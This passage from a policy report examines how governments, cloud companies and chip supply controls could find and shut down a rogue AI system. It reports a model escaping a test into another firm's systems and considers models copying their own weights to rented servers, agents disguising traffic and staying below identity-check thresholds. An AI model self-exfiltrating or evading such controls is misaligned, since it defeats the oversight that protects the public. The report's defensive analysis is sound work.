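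A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so it would lose far more by disobeying than by shutting down. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could afford the fine. The more serious threat to such a company is probably that the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order.

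The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Two days before its introduction, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents in testing, as well as systems that nobody outside the company can use, and that the breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The government could argue that the test ended when the models escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it. The Fable 5 jailbreak might not have qualified either, because researchers had demonstrated a weakness and no covered incident had clearly taken place.

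At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when it would otherwise lapse. Democrats have won control of both chambers. President Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if that happened, but Giella (2026) notes in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties sometimes agree.

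### Stolen and downloaded weights

Suppose a covered model gets hold of its own weights and starts a copy on a rented server in Finland. This would be a covered incident, so the Secretary could order the developer to shut the model down. The developer could do so on its own servers but could not turn off the copy. It would also have to preserve records that might help investigators find the copy. The order would not bind the Finnish hosting company, which does not sell the model. If the developer shut down everything it controlled, defenders could lose the restricted version while the unrestricted copy kept running.

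If a spy or a criminal stole the weights, the Secretary might have no grounds for an order. The bill lists an AI system that gains access to its own weights, but not a person who steals them. Later damage by the stolen copy might count as an incident, but the order would still go to the developer.

Open-weight models are an even worse fit. Many cost too little to meet the $100 million test, probably including the small Qwen model in Air and colleagues' experiment. It is also unclear whether offering a file for download counts as making a system available through a hosted service "or other similar mechanism". Even if it does, a developer cannot stop a model running on somebody else's machine. Lieu described the problem as one of "advanced closed-weight models" in an August interview on his office's website (2026).

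The Department of Homeland Security could narrow this gap a little. It would have to update the bill's definitions every year and consider how companies make weights available. A large cloud company that sells access to an open-weight model might already qualify if it earned enough from the model, and the department could then order the company to stop running it. The order would not affect customers who rent an empty server and install their own copy.

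Export law does not solve the problem either, because the regulations exempt software that has already spread widely. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but had largely given up by 2000 because people could copy and publish the software at almost no cost. R Street argues that export controls can only work where physical chokepoints exist. Anthropic's servers were such a chokepoint in the Fable 5 case, but the only chokepoint for a downloaded model is the hardware it runs on. Against a loose copy, the defender therefore has to aim orders and warrants at that hardware and the companies that own it.

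### Powers in the European Union and China

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power also applies to developers outside Europe, but it covers only the European market, so an American company could comply and keep running the model elsewhere.

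China can restrict its own companies' models, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that countries relying on Chinese open-weight models could lose access to future versions. China's Cybersecurity Law also allows the authorities, with central government approval, to limit network communications in a region during a major security incident. This power is much broader than an order against one developer, and it could affect a copy that nobody has located. Neither power would help much against a downloaded model on a server abroad.

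### Five legal forms for a defensive AI

An AI system has no legal powers of its own, so what it may do depends on who operates it. The five main possibilities are a private security company, the police, the army, a security service, and the state's sovereign authority itself. In the last case, the AI would take over functions of government or closely advise the head of government. The table applies these five cases to an opponent with copies in the United States, Finland and India, assuming the defender is American.

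| Operator | Copy in the United States | Copies in Finland and India |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | May remove it from a client's server | May do the same for clients there |
| Police | May delete it with a warrant | Need help from local police |
| Army | Normally may not act against the country's own citizens | May act within the law of war, but the other state may see an attack |
| Security service | May investigate secretly, within special rules | May disable it secretly, at the risk of a crisis if anyone finds out |
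| Sovereign | May do whatever the constitution allows the government to do | Faces the same risk of conflict as the army |

Police powers allow entry without the owner's consent, so they could be used to reach the copy in the United States, but police usually need evidence of a crime. They would have it if the AI system had broken into a server. If it instead rents servers with honestly earned money and gains influence through persuasion, police may have no grounds to act until it is too late. The defender can act faster if the hosting company cooperates, because the company can suspend a customer for breaking its terms without anyone proving a crime.

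Whether it is legal to use a model in a particular way can depend on who operates it. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that press reports in June 2026 described Anthropic as helping the National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. A private customer who used the model to break into the same foreign computers could go to prison.

A defender could act faster and more freely by giving its AI the last form in the table, but it would lose most of the outside checks on that AI. If the AI's goals turned out to be wrong, the police and courts might have no authority to stop it, whereas a judge can still review the mistakes of a police AI.

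### Private firms acting for the state

In August 2026 a US presidential memorandum set up a programme in which approved private firms, under federal control, can spy on foreign cybercriminals and disrupt their computer systems. Ordinarily a firm that did this would be breaking the law.

According to Just Security, the targets include any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against the US government, an American or US interests, unless it is part of a foreign government or works wholly under one's direction. The firms may treat a group as a target unless the intelligence agencies can show that it is connected to a government. The memorandum forbids operations that are likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law. It does not exclude operations carried out by AI agents.

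A foreign gang running an open-weight model would be a natural target. A gang that a government shelters but does not fully direct would be one too, although attacking it could provoke that government. It is less clear whether a rogue AI with no owner would qualify, because the definition covers groups, and software that acts for nobody may not be one. The programme gives firms permission only under American law, so police in Finland or India would still see a firm that broke into a local server as a criminal.

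The programme could give the defender many more skilled people, along with AI models the government does not have. Just Security warns about losing control of the AI agents these firms might use. It recommends realistic testing before any operation, certification of each system by senior officials, real-time monitoring, a way for operators to shut an agent down, tamper-proof logs and a narrower list of targets. These safeguards would slow the agents down, but without them the defender might release a harmful AI system of its own.

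### How long an order takes

If every copy of an AI system made another each hour, roughly the pace of Air and colleagues' agents, one copy would become 64 in six hours. Anthropic had longer than that to withdraw Fable 5. A shortage of suitable servers would slow real growth, but an order that takes hours can still come too late to stop the first few copies.

The number of people who have to obey a shutdown order matters more than how quickly an official can sign it. The Fable 5 order was fast because Anthropic controlled every running copy. Shutting down 64 copies at 20 hosting companies would require up to 20 orders, some from foreign courts, and the copies at the slowest company to comply could replace those the others had deleted.

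The PlugX operation took far longer. About 11 months passed between the discovery of the control server and the first American warrant, and deleting the malware took roughly five more, at an average of about 30 computers a day. The delay did limited harm to the operation because the infected computers stayed in place and kept accepting commands. Deletions at that rate would not keep up with an opponent that added more than 30 machines a day.

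The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar weakness, because it would give a company up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. Once the Secretary knew of the incident, however, the Secretary could issue the order without waiting for a court.

Acting before a judge has reviewed the evidence saves time, but it makes mistakes more likely, and they can be slow to correct. The Fable 5 order took less than seven hours to carry out, and Anthropic then needed more than two weeks to get it lifted.

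## Cloud and network companies as enforcers

A cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes, without a warrant, for breaking its terms of service. It also knows which account is using which chips, how long it uses them and who is paying, while no outsider has comparable information about chips that an opponent owns.

Cloud companies can shut down almost every copy they find on their own machines, so they can make s close to 1 in the formula for the removal rate, h = f × s. Finding the copies is harder, because a company that rents out chips usually can't see what its customers run on them.

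### Four roles for cloud companies

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed four roles for cloud companies in enforcing AI rules. The paper mainly considers large AI developers, but one of its examples is disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. The table gives the paper's view of what each role requires and how feasible it was in 2024.

| Role | What the company needs | Feasibility |
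|---|---|---|
| Securing models and data | Locks, guards, access controls, firewalls | Enough against opportunists, but not against well-funded experts |
| Keeping records | Stored billing, login and usage data | High, as companies already do this |
| Verifying customers and their work | Identity checks and measurements of chip use, power and network traffic | Likely for identity and large jobs, but not for details of code or data |
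| Enforcing rules | Control over accounts and hardware | High for closing an account, but not yet possible for stopping a particular model |

Security matters to the defender because nobody can recall stolen model weights. Once investigators know that an account belongs to an opponent, its records may show who paid for it.

Verification is the most difficult role. Customers can hardly fake how many chips they rented and for how long, even if they give a false name or billing address. From those two numbers, the cloud company can calculate the most computing a customer could have done. Power use and traffic between machines also help the company tell whether a job is training or inference.

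In one set of experiments, software using such measurements distinguished between AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that real data centres are more varied than the test data, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. If a detector with that error rate checked 100,000 customers, ten of them harmful, it would wrongly flag about 5,000 innocent ones. Recognising inference would also not be enough to identify harmful customers, because many ordinary customers run it too.

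To stop one particular model on all its machines, a cloud company would have to inspect its customers' code or data. Some companies sell "confidential computing", which makes such inspection technically impossible. Heim and colleagues hope the technology will eventually let customers prove certain facts about their work without revealing the rest. An opponent would not volunteer such proof, so it would help the defender only if companies refused to serve customers who did not provide it.

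### Know-your-customer checks

Banks have to establish who their clients are before serving them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a similar duty for companies that rent out large amounts of compute. A customer would have to prove it is incorporated and name its directors and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). The cloud company would check these details against government registries, ask what the compute was for and watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose. It would also report high-risk customers to the government.

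These checks could be a real obstacle for an AI agent acting alone. Egan and Heim mention that an AI model might seek more compute to copy itself, and argue that companies should verify that their customers are legitimate legal entities. An agent would then need a false identity or a human helper.

However, the scheme would not cover small operations. Egan and Heim suggest starting with customers who use about as much compute as it took to train GPT-4, an estimated $50 million worth. The three rented machines in the earlier example cost at most $4,300 a month, so the rent would take almost a thousand years to reach that total. Egan and Heim accept this gap because a threshold low enough to catch every harmful model would burden the whole industry and produce too much information to be useful. A published threshold also gives customers a reason to stay just below it, as bank customers did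 when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000.

The history of banking also suggests that a duty to check customers achieves little until somebody enforces it. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Compliance is expensive, though. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion preventing financial crime in 2022.

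### American rules and bills

In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the rule would also cover foreign resellers and let the government restrict malicious hackers' access to American cloud services.

The proposal rested partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation did not remove the legal basis for the identity checks, which came from an order Trump had signed in January 2021. Even so, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed.

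BIS does not treat cloud computing as an export, so a Chinese company can rent advanced chips that it is not allowed to buy. To close this gap, the House voted 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 for a bill that would let BIS require licences for remote access and punish violations, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* covers access by a "foreign person" over a network, including negligent access.

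Two senators had introduced their own version in December 2025, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025). The House bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. In June 2026 the advocacy group FDD Action was still campaigning for it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news report on the Office of Senator Banks' website, named three other chip bills as likely additions to the annual defence bill, but not this one.

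Like the emergency economic powers, the Remote Access Security Act would suit cases where a foreign gang or rival state rents American chips. It would be less useful against an American gang or a rogue AI with no owner.

A narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), two members of the House introduced it on 26 June 2026. Reporting would be voluntary, so the bill would mainly help companies that already want to cooperate.

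### Market shares and the removal rate

Three American companies took 61% of world revenue from cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, with Amazon Web Services at 26%, Microsoft at 19% and Google at 16%. Oracle and the Chinese company Alibaba had 4% each, and SpaceX had 3%. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reported these shares from Synergy Research Group figures.

Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Revenue is a poor guide to who owns AI chips because it also includes income from ordinary servers and storage.

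Suppose that each new chip an opponent obtains is equally likely to be any AI chip in the world, and that the five companies immediately cut off every chip of theirs that it obtains, while nobody else does anything. The opponent then keeps only 29% of its new chips. If it would otherwise have doubled every 30 days, it now doubles about every 103 days. To stop it from growing, the owners of the remaining chips would have to remove about 0.7% of the opponent's chips a day, compared with 2.3% without the five companies' help.

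So even perfect enforcement by the five largest owners would only slow the opponent, but it would make everyone else's task much easier. The defender can also reach many of the other owners, such as CoreWeave, an American company that must obey American orders. But the five will miss some copies, and an opponent that notices where its accounts survive will prefer those suppliers. If it got all its new chips from companies that never acted, it would double every 30 days again until their spare chips ran out. The 71% also includes chips that the owners use for their own services, so the five probably have a smaller share of the chips that a stranger can rent.

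### Measures against autonomous hacking agents

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a study in March 2026 of AI agents that could run long hacking campaigns without human direction, at the level of the best criminal groups. Ee, Rosen and colleagues, in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, found that even the major cloud companies checked their customers' identity only for billing. A credit card or bank account was usually enough, though business customers might also need a tax number. Under the heading "Disrupt", the study recommends customer checks that work on AI agents and a graduated response:

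- On early signs of a harmful agent, the cloud company suspends its login credentials or slows down its chips.
- When the evidence of a major risk is strong enough, staff at the site cut the power, cooling or network connection by hand. The study prefers physical switches for this, since a skilled agent might sabotage digital ones.

Internet providers would watch for traffic typical of unrestricted AI agents, isolate networks the agents had broken into and discard the agents' messages. Companies and governments would share what they found to take down the agents' domains and addresses quickly.

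Ee and colleagues describe many of the measures as theoretical or untested, and offer them as illustrations for further research. They think that in many cases defenders can only slow an operation down or make it more expensive. They consider a decisive shutdown more likely before an agent has spread across several countries and cloud companies.

Their best example of a successful response comes from Anthropic, a model developer. In September 2025, it discovered that hackers, probably backed by the Chinese state, were using its Claude models to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic took roughly ten days to deal with the operation, including banning the accounts. If cloud companies found and closed each harmful account after ten days on average, they would remove about 10% of them a day, far more than the 2.3% needed in the earlier example. But Anthropic could see what the hackers were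 asking its models to do, while a cloud company would have to work from much weaker signs.

Those signs may also be spread across several companies. *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, by Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues, proposes an exchange where model developers and cloud companies would pool warnings and coordinate their responses. Egan and Heim had already warned that American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, and recommended that the government publish guidance.

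### Domains, traffic and hosting companies

Network operators can act against servers they do not own. A domain registry can delete a web address or, under a court order, redirect it to a server run by the police. An internet provider can discard all traffic to a particular machine, a practice called blackholing. If a hosting company tolerates criminals, the larger networks that connect it to the internet can disconnect the whole company.

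This last measure had a large but temporary effect in November 2008. McColo, a hosting company in California, housed the servers that controlled several of the world's largest botnets, networks of hijacked computers that sent spam. A *Washington Post* reporter showed evidence of this to two of McColo's internet carriers, which cut the company off on 11 November without a court order. Spam worldwide then fell by roughly two thirds.

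Four days later, McColo got back online for some hours through another carrier, and the operators of one botnet moved its control to a server in Russia. Another botnet, Srizbi, was programmed to look for replacement domains if it lost its servers. The security company FireEye registered these domains first, which kept Srizbi's operators from regaining control for about two weeks, but it stopped because of the cost. The operators then registered the next domains and took back the botnet through servers in Estonia. By March 2009, about four months after the disconnection, Google found that spam had returned to its old level.

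Four months was a substantial gain from two companies' decisions, and a defender could use that time to find the people responsible. But the carriers had disabled hundreds of thousands of computers by disconnecting a few servers that controlled them. The copies in Air and colleagues' experiment had no such server, so a defender would have to cut off each machine separately. A disconnected copy could keep running, but it could no longer use the internet to reach victims, pay its rent or copy itself to other machines.

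Ee and colleagues expect capable agents to make their traffic harder to recognise by changing how they communicate, and to move to other countries faster than officials can coordinate. Anonymity networks such as Tor can also hide a server's location from internet providers. The study cites an estimate that a defender who spent about $80,000 running Tor relays could have a 90% chance of locating a given hidden server within a month. Defenders could afford that for one important server but not for thousands of copies. Shutting down large parts of the internet, the most drastic option the study mentions, would harm nearly everyone.

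### Stolen accounts, resellers and private machines

Identity checks do little good if an opponent breaks into a legitimate customer's account and uses the cloud company's chips through it. The company has to notice unusual activity or wait for the customer to report an unexpected bill. Closing the account could interrupt a hospital's or a shop's own work, so the company would do better to cancel the stolen credentials and remove only what the intruder installed. That takes longer, because someone has to work out which programs belong to the customer.

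Small resellers also weaken detection. A reseller rents machines from a large company and rents them out to its own clients, whom the large company may know nothing about. Egan and Heim would have cloud companies investigate such arrangements where relevant, but only for customers above their high threshold. The 2024 proposal went further by including foreign resellers. The burden would have fallen on many firms with few staff. i2Coalition, a trade body for web hosts, cloud companies and domain registrars, says in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that most of its members are small or medium-sized businesses. A small firm may have nobody on duty at night to answer a warning. The large company can still cut off the reseller, as the carriers did with McColo, but all the reseller's other clients then lose service too.

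Cloud companies have no direct control over an open-weight model running on a privately owned machine. They have no rental account to close, no usage record and no customer to identify. Ee and colleagues note that developers also can no longer monitor a model once attackers host it themselves. The owner's internet provider can see that the machine sends and receives data, but encryption usually hides the contents. The defender may learn of such a machine only when a victim reports an attack and investigators trace it to the machine. The internet provider can then disconnect the line, but the police still need a warrant and an address to seize the machine.

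## Control over the supply of AI chips

Cloud companies can't control an AI system that someone runs on their own machines, but that person first had to get the chips from somebody. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips or the equipment used to produce them, and the governments with authority over those companies can decide who may buy their products.

### From design to finished chip

Nvidia, the American company that leads in chip design, has no factories. It sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints them onto silicon discs with lithography machines. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. The leading maker is SK Hynix in South Korea. In the last step, packaging, a company (usually TSMC) mounts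 the processor and the memory on a single base.

| Step | Leading company | Country | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | Over 60% of the world's AI compute |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | 100% |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | 70% of all contract chipmaking (2025), 90% for the most advanced chips (2020) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | South Korea | More than half (2025) |
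| Packaging of AI chips | TSMC | Taiwan | Most |

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts Nvidia's share of graphics processors for data centres at over 90%. The lower figure in the table comes from Epoch AI, which also counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Design is a weaker chokepoint than fabrication, because Google can use its own chips instead of Nvidia's, but those chips still depend on EUV machines and advanced memory.

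According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and memory limited how many AI chips the industry could make in 2025, while processors were less scarce. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) still describes memory as the bottleneck. With so little spare supply, a buyer who loses one source will struggle to find another.

No single government controls the whole supply chain. The United States applies its export law to many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, but it also needs its allies' cooperation. The Dutch government, for example, has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China.

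### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control compute more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, because it has four useful properties.

Large clusters of AI chips can be detected by their power use and size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's most widely used chip in 2023 and 2024, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The buildings for such clusters can be as large as several football fields. An owner could still hide a cluster underground or inside a factory, and finding it would not reveal which models it runs.

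Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Hackers may get in, but the owner can expel them after noticing the intrusion. Information is much harder to withhold. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

The third property is that compute is quantifiable. Inspectors can count an owner's chips, look up how many operations each can perform per second, and work out the most computing the owner could do.

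Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, as the table shows, which would make an international chip registry possible. Each chip would carry a unique identifier, and makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Hardly anyone could evade the registry by making unregistered "ghost chips", because advanced chip factories are so difficult to build. Sastry and colleagues say that nobody has yet settled how to attach the identifiers cheaply, and they worry that governments could misuse the records.

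Small computing operations are harder to detect, and Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding them from any controls, partly to protect privacy. Control over chips is therefore mainly useful against opponents that need thousands of them.

### How long an opponent's chips stay useful

A ban on sales leaves an opponent's existing chips running, so in the model of growth and removal it lowers the growth rate g but does not change the removal rate h. The opponent that started with 1,000 chips and lost 1% of them a day while adding new ones had about 10,600 after 180 days. If a ban had kept it from getting new chips, it would have had about 165. With a ban and no removals, it would still have had all 1,000.

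The effect of a ban on a large buyer depends on how fast everyone else's computing power is growing. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total sold by January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. If sales keep growing at this rate, the world's stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that the stock grew even faster in 2025, when it tripled.

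Suppose an opponent has 10% of the world's AI compute, cannot make chips and has been buying at the same pace as everyone else, so about 84% of its compute is in chips less than two years old. Suppose also that each chip works for exactly five years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though people disagree about the exact figure. The table shows what happens if all sales to this opponent stop while the rest of the world's compute grows 2.5-fold each year.

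| Years after the ban | Opponent's compute still working | Its share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 1 | 98% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 95% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 85% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 61% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

After two years the opponent has nearly all its chips, but probably too small a share of the world's compute to compete in training the largest models. If growth elsewhere slowed to 1.5 times a year after the ban, it would still have about 4.5% by then. Its capacity to run AI agents could fall behind even faster. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for this work grew much more than the world's raw compute, which grew 2.6 times.

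An opponent that only wants to break into computers does not have to keep up with anyone. If better software doubled each chip's output on the same work every year, the chips still running after three years would do nearly seven times as much as the whole stock did when the ban began. The ban would have left this opponent weaker relative to the defender, but the better software would have made it more dangerous to a hospital that had not improved its security.

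A ban also has no effect on an opponent that hijacks chips instead of buying them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch AI estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. A rogue AI running on 1,000 hijacked H100s would use 0.005% of that.

### Export rules and smuggling

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, weaker versions that stayed within the limits, until the US government banned those too in October 2023. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia introduced the heavily downgraded H20 in February 2024, and the government blocked it in April 2025.

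The United States then loosened its policy. It allowed H20 sales again in the summer of 2025. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for the much stronger H200 case by case, limiting volumes and requiring testing in the United States.

People who want to preserve the American lead disagree about such sales. IFP, an American think tank, opposed an earlier proposal to sell China the B30A, which would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20, partly because sales to China may leave fewer chips for customers elsewhere, since factories cannot quickly make more. Nvidia argues that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers away from its Chinese rival Huawei. But this dependence helps a defender only if it is prepared to stop the sales later, and by then the opponent will have more chips.

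Smugglers have moved large numbers of chips into China despite the rules. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Known cases account for nearly 300,000, so the low end of the range involves little guesswork. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* adds that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled through Malaysia.

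On these figures, the controls have failed to stop large-scale smuggling but have probably still slowed China down. The median estimate of what has been smuggled is only about 3% of the world's stock. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Smuggling on this scale matters more when the opponent is small, because a gang that wanted 500 chips would need less than a thousandth of what smugglers have probably taken to China.

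Prosecutors have caught only a small part of this trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Epoch AI assumes a price of $25,000 per chip in its sales data, which would make this about 6,400 chips, or 1% of its median estimate. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia, and alleged that they had used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Such cases may deter other smugglers, but chips that have already reached China usually stay there.

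### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors would be harder to fool if a chip could prove roughly where it was. The usual proposal relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. If the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the distance d in kilometres is at most

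d = 150 × t,

because the signal had to travel both ways.

Suppose an exporter says that a chip is in Singapore, and a server there gets a reply from the chip in 4 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal could travel only 600 kilometres each way in that time, so the chip can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. The chip is probably much closer than 600 kilometres, since signals travel about a third slower in optical fibre and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Using several servers narrows down the area further.

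A slow reply is much less informative. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be 4,500 kilometres away or in the next street on a congested network. The test can therefore clear an honest owner, but it cannot prove that a chip is in China. An offline chip will not reply at all. In both cases the authorities have a reason to visit the site, but no evidence of smuggling. If someone extracts the secret key, a device in Singapore can answer for a chip that has left the country.

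Even a perfect location check would not show who is using the chip or what it is running. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia, and a rogue AI can hijack one in Finland, without anyone moving the hardware.

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on advanced chips sold abroad and make exporters report suspected diversion. Unless such a law takes effect, the checks are voluntary for customers. In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips, including where they are, but customers have to install it themselves, so a smuggler can leave it out.

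Tracking can also put buyers off. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown functions, which the company denied. If tracking makes customers distrust American chips, the defender may learn more about each chip but be able to track fewer of them.

### Strong models on fewer or older chips

Chip controls work best if dangerous abilities need a lot of compute, but the amount needed keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Newer chips and lower profit margins explain some of this, so an opponent with only old chips would not get the full benefit. But it could still download a better or smaller model. Epoch AI expects the abilities of the best models to become widely available, without restrictions,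 in less than a year.

Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help. It worked out the flaws by studying published security fixes that had not yet reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000, and no plausible limit on chip sales could prevent spending on that scale.

Larger open-weight models are easier to control because they need more chips. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, its weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, so holding them in memory would take 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The Qwen model in Air and colleagues' experiment needed only one chip per copy.

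Woodward and Rogoyski report on British and American government tests of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Chip controls may have contributed to this gap, but the tests don't isolate their effect from differences in data, methods or staff. One success in ten could still be enough for an opponent that can keep trying.

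The number of chips also keeps growing, so leaking even a small share of them becomes more serious over time. Li and Bye calculate that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or billions using models that need less compute. If 0.1% of that compute reached an opponent, the opponent could run tens to hundreds of thousands of agents using the most capable models.

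### Chinese chips and rare earths

China can replace some of the chips it cannot import. According to Epoch AI, Huawei was reportedly aiming to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910B and 910C chips in 2025. Epoch AI's sales data treat a 910B as roughly a third of an H100 and a 910C as about three quarters, so the target would equal 140,000 to 310,000 H100-equivalents. By comparison, Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in one quarter of 2026. The same page puts the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

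Huawei's chips also tend to have more defects, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many it can finish. A ban would therefore still hold China back for now. But it would also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop their own memory and lithography machines, which would eventually weaken the chokepoint. A criminal gang or a rogue AI could not build such an industry, though it might buy chips from one.

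China has a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. On 9 October 2025 its Ministry of Commerce announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export many products that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Like the American rules, these applied to goods made in other countries. The ministry said it would review applications involving advanced chips case by case.

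President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, but the two governments reached a truce at the end of the month. China suspended the October rules for a year. It had used its control over the supply they covered to get the United States to suspend, also for a year, a new rule that extended the US export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms.

Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors as the United States. But the country that would suffer less overall may give in first if the damage falls on industries it must keep running. Before a defender cuts off chips to a rival state, it therefore needs stocks or other suppliers of the materials the rival could withhold. A rogue AI without a state's backing could not retaliate by withholding materials.

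## Electricity, buildings and physical enforcement

Every AI system runs on chips in a physical location, even if nobody knows where. The chips draw electricity, turn nearly all of it into heat and sit in a building that somebody owns. Whether the defender can detect them from outside depends mainly on how many are in one place.

### The power use of 100, 10,000 and a million chips

Nvidia's GB300, one of the strongest AI chips on the market, draws 1,400 watts by itself. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* puts the total at 2.12 kilowatts per chip after adding the host processor, the network cards and a share of the cooling. If every chip runs at full power, n chips need

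P = 2.12 × n kilowatts.

The table also shows how many racks the chips fill, at 72 to a rack.

| Chips | Power | Racks | Comparable electricity user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 MW | 2 | A shop with a lot of refrigeration |
| 10,000 | 21 MW | 139 | A large factory, such as a paper mill |
| 1,000,000 | 2,120 MW | about 13,900 | More than two and a half cities the size of San Diego |

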